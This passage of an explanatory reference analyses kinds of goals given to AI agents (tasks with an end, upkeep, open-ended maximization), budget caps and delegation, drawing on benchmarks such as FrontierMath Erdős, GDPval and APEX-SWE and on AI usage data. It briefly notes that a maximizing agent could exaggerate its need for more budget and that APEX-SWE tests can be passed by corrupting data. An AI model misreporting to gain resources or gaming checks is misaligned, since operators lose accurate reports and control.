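$$c + \sum_i B_i \le B$$

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that if this rule holds at every level, the whole tree of agents stays within the first agent's budget, even with retries, because they draw on the same budget. L3M applies a similar rule to "fuel", which it counts in model calls. An agent can lend fuel to its helpers, but L3M refuses any loan larger than what the agent has left. The proof for L3M that a tree stays within its budget covers only one round of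 loans.

The rule also needs careful programming. If two helpers check a shared budget at the same moment, both may see €10 left and each start an €8 job, overspending by €6. Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns, which wasn't designed to estimate how common they are, includes 11 incidents attributed to delegation errors of this kind. In Khan's tests, a program without coordination overspent in all 30 runs, while three coordinated versions never did. One of the three used an ordinary counter that only one helper could update at a time.

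### Short tasks without end

"Cut the energy bill by 1 percent this week" has both a target and a deadline. If the operator repeats it every week, each time starting from the latest bill, the agent has to cut the bill by 41 percent in a year. This series of bounded tasks is a minimization goal, because no bill is ever low enough to end it. The hall can lose its safety margin a little at a time, even if no single week's agent plans ahead.

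Some software prevents agents from renewing their own work. In *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), an agent may change its plan within a subtask but can't create new subtasks with their own budgets. An L3M agent that has to wait for an event can set a condition that wakes it, but each condition can wake it only a limited number of times, and the agent can set at most sixteen conditions.

Limits on each task don't stop an operator from renewing it every Monday without checking the results. The operator also needs limits for the whole series, such as an annual budget and a minimum temperature margin. Comparing the hall with its condition before the first task would help, because a comparison with last week would miss a slow decline.

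### $300 per problem

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, combined a target with two caps. They gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularized. Each model had one attempt per problem. The attempt ended when a program accepted the model's proof or disproof, or when the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and stopped below the spending cap both times. The other four models solved none.

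The researchers also ran Astra with larger budgets, different settings and repeated attempts. Across all attempts, it solved five of the problems for over $220,000 in total, compared with two for roughly $20,000 in the benchmark run. That is about $10,000 each for the first two solutions and about $67,000 each for the other three. Epoch AI warns in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the additional attempts were less systematic and don't count as a benchmark score.

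A metering mistake gives a better idea of what Astra would have solved under a higher cap. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the program used those of a cheaper model, and attempts that seemed to reach $300 had actually cost $545 to $572. Astra solved a third problem in that run for $405, but the researchers left that solution out of its score. The extra spending across the whole run came to about $17,000 for that one additional solution. On that basis, raising the $300 cap would be worthwhile for a sponsor who values a solution at $20,000, but not for one who values it at $10,000. However, one solution is very little evidence, and Astra might have worked differently if its budget display had been right.

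For the last two problems, the sponsor may have to pay for more attempts as well as raise the cap. Astra solved them for $363 and $617, but each in only one of three attempts.

Access to another tool can matter more than more runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* compared repeated runs of several AI systems on a set of math problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other system had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, and Epoch AI says the most obvious explanation is that only ChatGPT Agent could search the web. In that case, loosening the limit on what a system could do would probably have helped much more than allowing more runs.

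Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The count includes Astra's five, but it covers solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it doesn't show whether Astra would have solved more with a larger budget.

### What a cap costs

Suppose each hour of the energy-saving agent's computing time costs €0.25. The operator does best with a cap of 400 hours, where the shadow price has fallen to €0.25. The agent then saves €200 and its computing time costs €100, for a net gain of €100. With a cap of 100 hours, the net gain is €75, or €25 less.

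But if each hour also causes an average of €0.25 in damage, for instance through faulty changes to the cooling, another hour is worthwhile only if it saves more than €0.50. The best cap is then 100 hours. In general, the operator should raise a cap as long as the shadow price exceeds the cost of another unit, including the risk. The agent can help estimate the shadow price, although a maximizer would have reason to exaggerate it.

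The first steps of a task often bring most of the benefit. In *OPT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models could improve simple solutions to 20 machine-learning tasks towards the level of human experts. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, closed 53 percent of the gap in five steps, 58 percent in ten and 61 percent in twenty. A cap of ten steps would have halved the work and reduced the improvement by only three percentage points. Newer models may benefit more from a long run.

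In other work, a cap that is slightly too low can yield no improvement at all. Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, had 64 trial runs to improve an agent's instructions for simulated household tasks. They divided the runs equally between four parts of the instructions, but 16 runs per part were too few for their method to accept any change. When they used 32 runs on the most important part alone, the agent's success rate rose from 64.2 to 76.1 percent. (With all 64 runs on that part it reached 72.4 percent, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.) On the smooth savings curve, splitting the time would have been better, since four 16-hour searches would save €160 in total and one 64-hour search only €80.

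Mathematics is an unusually good case for lifting a spending cap, because a separate program can check a formal proof and an agent without network access can use its budget for little except more thinking. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company hadn't spent a lot on each problem and could go much further. In the server hall, a larger budget could mean more changes to equipment that customers depend on, as well as more thinking. The operator could still give the agent more time to think without expanding the short list of things it may do.

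## Which kind of goal dominates valuable work

An operator loses little by capping a job that would have ended anyway, so it matters how much valuable work has an end. Drexler thinks nearly all of it does or could, while Gwern's argument suggests that some of the largest gains come from goals with no end. A third possibility is that most work is upkeep. These claims are hard to test, partly because the same hour of work can count as evidence for all three.

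### One repair, three goals

Suppose a network switch fails in the server hall and a technician replaces it. The technician has an achievement goal, which is written on the ticket as "replace the switch in rack 14". The operations team that wrote the ticket has a maintenance goal, to keep the network running. The company that employs the team has a maximization goal, to make as much profit as it can. The repair alone doesn't determine which of these is the goal of the work.

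The top-level goal isn't always a maximization goal. A fire station would replace the same switch to stay ready for emergency calls, and it isn't trying to maximize any quantity.

When work is delegated, the kind of goal an agent has depends on the instruction it receives. An agent that gets only the ticket has an achievement goal, whatever the company's own goal is, because people still decide which tickets to write. If the agent gets the team's job, it also has to write the tickets. If it gets the company's goal, it may also decide whether the hall should have a network team.

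A firm that seeks unlimited profit can still divide its work into jobs that end, so Drexler and Gwern could agree on every fact about how firms work today. They disagree about how broad a goal people will give agents once agents can handle broad ones.

### Counting tasks, hours or money

Even at a single level, the answer depends on the unit. Here is an invented month's work for the hall's staff. The last column estimates how much the company would lose if that work stopped for the month and the automatic controls ran alone.

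| Work | Tasks | Hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing tickets | 40 | 60 | €6,000 |
| Keeping the hall running | 1 | 90 | €10,000 |
| Cutting the energy bill as far as possible | 1 | 10 | €20,000 |

Achievement goals account for 95 percent of the tasks, maintenance goals for 56 percent of the hours, and the goal of minimizing the bill for 56 percent of the money.

The figures in the money column also depend on what would happen if the work weren't done. If the automatic controls failed too, the hall would soon overheat and the company might lose €300,000 in payments from customers. Upkeep would then be worth far more than everything else combined. Much of the value of maintenance is hard to see because it consists of losses that didn't happen.

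Counting tasks is no easier, because someone has to decide where one task ends and the next begins. For example, Google's cooling system chooses new settings every five minutes, so a year of its work can be counted as one maintenance goal or as 105,120 completed decisions.

### Seventeen tasks of a systems administrator

O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists typical tasks for hundreds of occupations. Virginia Career VIEW's *Network and Computer Systems Administrators* reproduces the 17 core tasks that O*NET 29.1 lists for the people who would run the server hall's network. The table sorts these tasks by whether a single assignment of that kind would have an end. The classification is this reference's own illustration, and another reader could reasonably classify several tasks differently.

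| Kind of goal | Core tasks, shortened |
|---|---|
| Achievement (8) | Design and test systems; recommend improvements; discuss problems with users; train people; load media and install software; work out what customers need; arrange purchases; diagnose and fix faults |
| Maintenance (5) | Maintain networks and computers; watch the master consoles; monitor network performance; keep logs; look after email or antivirus software |
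| Both (4) | Back up data and recover from disasters; plan and install security measures; start and stop the network and keep control records; check equipment records for signs that something needs repair |
| Maximization (0) | None |

On this reading, achievement goals are the largest group. But most of the administrator's tasks that have an endpoint also serve an ongoing purpose. If we classify tasks by purpose instead, all four mixed tasks become maintenance, and so do fixing faults and discussing existing problems with users, since both restore a service. Maintenance then accounts for 11 of the 17 tasks.

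None of the tasks is to maximize a quantity. Recommending improvements comes closest, because the list sets no level of performance at which the administrator should stop.

Neither count measures how administrators spend their time. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) describes O*NET's task statements as representative examples rather than a full list of what people in an occupation do. The single statement "maintain and administer computer networks" might cover half the working week.

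No published study seems to classify occupational tasks by kind of goal, though researchers have sorted O*NET's tasks in other ways. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, had language models label each task as generative, analytical, interactive, procedural or hybrid. *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (2026) classifies 41.5 percent of 13,417 core tasks as "monotonic", a property that lets agents sharing a task avoid coordinating. A task with any of these labels could be a one-off job or a standing duty.

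*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12,464 O*NET tasks into 18 activities according to what the work transforms and what it produces. Six of these activities (analysis, design, creative production, appraisal, advising and investigation) usually end in a finished product or judgement. They contain 4,500 tasks, or 36 percent. Another seven (administration, inspection, troubleshooting, record-keeping, emergency response, rule enforcement and keeping one's own skills current) mostly keep something in order. They contain 4,692 tasks, or 38 percent. The remaining quarter, which includes teaching and coordination, could belong to either group.

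That near tie depends on how I grouped their categories. If I count troubleshooting as a series of jobs that end, the split becomes 43 percent to 30 percent. Hua and colleagues also left out occupations that need little preparation, which probably removed a lot of cleaning and other routine upkeep, and they warn that their counts are not weighted by the labour market. None of the 18 definitions describes increasing a quantity without limit.

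### What people hand over now

Records of AI use offer more direct evidence about delegation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classified conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, by their main output. The conversations came from Anthropic's chat app and Cowork, another of its products, and 93 percent produced an identifiable output, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. In conversations about work, documents and reports were the most common output, at 20 percent.

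This fits Drexler's picture of people asking for one thing at a time, but the method favours that result, because a classifier that looks for a conversation's main output will usually find one. If an operator asks every Monday whether the hall's temperature log looks normal, the count would include 52 analyses a year without showing that they belonged to a maintenance goal.

The same data gives some evidence that valuable work doesn't have to be open-ended. Conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and people left more of the decisions to Claude when they wanted an app or website than when they wanted a translation. An app involves much more work and far more choices than a translation, but a person can still accept it as finished.

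Coding agents work for longer between instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Of these sessions, 25 percent were for writing code, 26 percent for fixing it, and 17 percent for operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it.

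In a typical session, the person made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Planning included deciding what counts as done. So people were delegating work at roughly the level of the technician's ticket and mostly keeping the operations team's decisions for themselves.

Over the seven months, operating software rose from 14 to 21 percent of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent. Together they fell from 47 to 40 percent, so the rise in operating software doesn't by itself show a shift towards maintenance. Neither category measures only maintenance, since deploying a program, for example, ends when the program is running.

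These sessions leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity and which would include an agent that checks a server every night. An earlier Anthropic report found that 77 percent of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about 50 percent in its chat app. Automated business use is therefore a place to look for maintenance goals, but the 77 percent figure doesn't measure how common they are, because automation covers one-off tasks such as translating 10,000 documents as well as ongoing ones such as supervising a server.

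### Benchmarks need something to grade

Two benchmarks from October 2025 try to represent economically valuable work, and almost everything in them is an achievement goal.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. Each task consists of a request and a deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experts based the tasks on their own past work, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average.

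*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives a written brief and any files it needs, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

These benchmarks show that a lot of paid work comes as jobs with an end, including jobs that take days or weeks. They can't show what share of all work takes this form, because their designers chose work that somebody could grade. Mazeika and colleagues started with 64 categories from the freelance platform Upwork and kept 43. Their exclusions included work that requires waiting to evaluate, such as search engine optimization, where the client wants a website to appear as high as possible in search results. That is close to a maximization goal, and they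 left it out because its results can't be judged on delivery, as a finished drawing can.

Companies had already selected which work to give freelancers before researchers studied it. A company can easily hire a freelancer to design a logo, but it may prefer an employee to keep its network running. GDPval also excludes work that involves communication between people, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that its tasks are precisely specified and don't allow clarifying questions.

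Suppose half of all working hours go to jobs with an end, and a benchmark's designers can grade 80 percent of those hours but only 10 percent of the rest. Jobs with an end would then make up 89 percent of the benchmark.

Benchmarks can also turn ongoing duties into tasks that end. In one GDPval task, the model acts as a federal grant manager and has to write a tool for assessing the risk of funding each applicant. Hua and colleagues point out that the real work of inspecting applicants and keeping records starts when somebody uses the tool. The task ends when the model hands it in. APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, similarly asks agents to debug outages like those in live systems. An agent passes by dealing with the outage it was given, while professional engineers also have to prevent future outages.

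Even a job with a clear end can be hard to grade. Hua and colleagues checked the 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, which involve connecting business and cloud services. In 13 of them, an agent could change established data and still pass every test. One of the 13 was to upload a file of users, and a script that scrambled every email address passed all six tests.

Patwardhan and colleagues calculate GDPval's monetary values by multiplying the time each task takes by the median hourly wage for the occupation. This makes tasks comparable, but within one occupation, a task can be worth more only if it takes longer. The method therefore can't detect that ten hours of energy saving brought in more money than ninety hours of upkeep.

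Maintenance and maximization goals can also be tested. BCOOLER's alternate-day trials graded a maintenance goal, and Vending-Bench grades a maximization goal by comparing final balances. Such tests need either a long trial or a simulation that covers a long period, which is probably one reason designers usually choose tasks with deliverables.

### How much of maintenance is upkeep

Software seems to offer strong evidence for maintenance goals, because organizations keep paying for a program long after its release. In the 1980s, companies put about as much effort into maintaining programs as developing new ones. GAO's *Federal Agencies' Maintenance of Computer Programs*, a 1981 report by the US Congress's auditors, says maintenance consumed a large share of the government's computing resources.

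But GAO's definition of maintenance covers all three kinds of goal. It includes removing defects, which mostly serves to keep a program working. It also includes making a program do more or different tasks, which is usually a series of achievement goals, and reducing operating costs, which could be a minimization goal.

The best-known breakdown of software maintenance comes from Bennet Lientz and Burton Swanson's survey of 487 data processing organizations, described in *Problems in application software maintenance*. Later writers have quoted the results inconsistently, and DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance* collects several versions. In one, 17.4 percent of maintenance was corrective (fixing faults), 18.2 percent was adaptive (adjusting to changes in the program's surroundings) and 60.3 percent was perfective (mainly improvements for users). In another, the first two categories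 together made up about 45 percent and improvements over 50 percent.

Improvements are the largest category in both versions. If maintenance took half of all effort, and only its corrective and adaptive parts count as keeping a program in working order, then upkeep was about a fifth of software work. This estimate combines rough figures from different sources, and software has changed a lot since then. Still, the reported share of spending after release can easily be twice the share that goes to maintenance goals. The Claude Code data is much newer, but it counts sessions rather than costs and covers only work that people brought to one AI product.

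Employment is another possible measure. Many jobs involve repairing machines, caring for patients, cleaning buildings or watching over equipment, and most of these exist to keep something in an acceptable condition. But an occupation's title doesn't show how its hours divide between kinds of goal. A nurse might keep one patient stable all night and also give vaccinations that take a minute each.

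Tomei and Klein Teeselink identify a group of jobs that reinforcement learning might suit unusually well, even though language models alone would help with them less. Most are monitoring and control jobs, such as air traffic controllers and power plant operators, where a program can verify outcomes and instruments give immediate feedback. The group also includes counsellors, and it made up 3.3 percent of 93.7 million US positions in 2022.

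That percentage is far too low as an estimate of maintenance work, because it omits most repairers, cleaners and carers. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index gives a score of zero to the 43.9 percent of tasks that need a body. Installation, maintenance and repair occupations average 11.7 out of 100, compared with 56.1 for computer and mathematical occupations. So even if upkeep takes most of people's working hours, a much smaller part of it may be available to AI agents that exist only as software.

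### Money from goals without a ceiling

The case for maximization goals starts with revenue. Like the energy-saving project in the hall, a few ranking or trading programs can affect large sums while accounting for very few tasks and hardly any working hours.

A platform's total advertising revenue overstates the value of its ranking program. Suppose a platform earns €100 million a year with the program and would earn €85 million if it showed posts in chronological order. The ranking is then worth €15 million a year, before subtracting any harm to users. The other €85 million depends on people who write posts, engineers who keep the servers running and staff who sell the advertisements. An estimate for the whole industry would need this comparison for each platform.

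Trading volume is an even worse measure, as Knight Capital showed when it traded a huge volume at a ruinous loss. Profit is better, but one trader's profit can be another's loss, so the winners' total profits may be much larger than the benefit to the economy.

Language-model agents also have maximization goals, as in harness optimization. Any developer working to raise a GDPval score has a similar goal. Each GDPval task ends, but Patwardhan and colleagues chose win rate as their main measure partly because they could keep replacing the human baseline with stronger models. An agent writing a report for the benchmark has an achievement goal, even though the company training it may want the highest score it can get.

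There is less evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic found that quantitative trading was among the Claude Code topics whose share rose most at weekends, along with gaming and the design of AI agents. It didn't report how much of the trading work involved an open-ended instruction. A request to "write a program that buys when the price falls by 5 percent" gives Claude an achievement goal, even if the program then trades for profit for years.

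The work of chief executives is perhaps the best test of whether the most valuable goals are open-ended. Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate this work as highly exposed to language models but poorly suited to reinforcement learning, because success is subjective and the setting is hard to simulate. If they are right, AI may help chief executives with memos and analyses well before it can take over the goal those documents are meant to advance.

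### What the counts can support

The claim that achievement goals dominate has the best direct evidence, but only for the instructions people currently give AI interactively. Most of those instructions ask for something a person can accept as finished, and the jobs can be large. The evidence doesn't show that achievement goals also dominate when work is measured by hours or economic value. Benchmarks add little evidence because their designers chose tasks that have an end.

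Maintenance could well take the most hours of human work, but the evidence for this is the general character of whole occupations and old figures for software maintenance that include a lot of new development. This claim is also the most likely to be affected by missing data, because AI would mostly do maintenance without a person in the conversation.

Many firms have maximization goals, and in ranking and trading they have already delegated these goals to programs. It is unknown whether maximization accounts for most of the value of delegated work. The sources on occupations and AI use contain almost no examples of it, but they record tasks and outputs, so they would probably miss open-ended goals even if such goals were common.

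A better test would take a random sample of instructions to AI agents from many firms, including scheduled and automated runs. For each one, researchers would record:

- whether the instruction includes a condition for stopping, and who decides that the agent has met it
- whether the same instruction starts again afterwards
- how many hours of human work it replaces
- how much the firm gains compared with its next-best option

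The second item would stop a nightly check from counting as 365 separate jobs. The last would show whether a few open-ended goals bring in most of the money. Repeating the survey each year would show whether firms are moving from assigning tickets towards setting profit targets.

Anthropic already has part of this data, but its classifier groups decisions about "what counts as done" with other planning decisions. Measuring those decisions separately, breaking the results down by the value of the work, and including non-interactive use would give direct evidence on the dispute between Drexler and Gwern.
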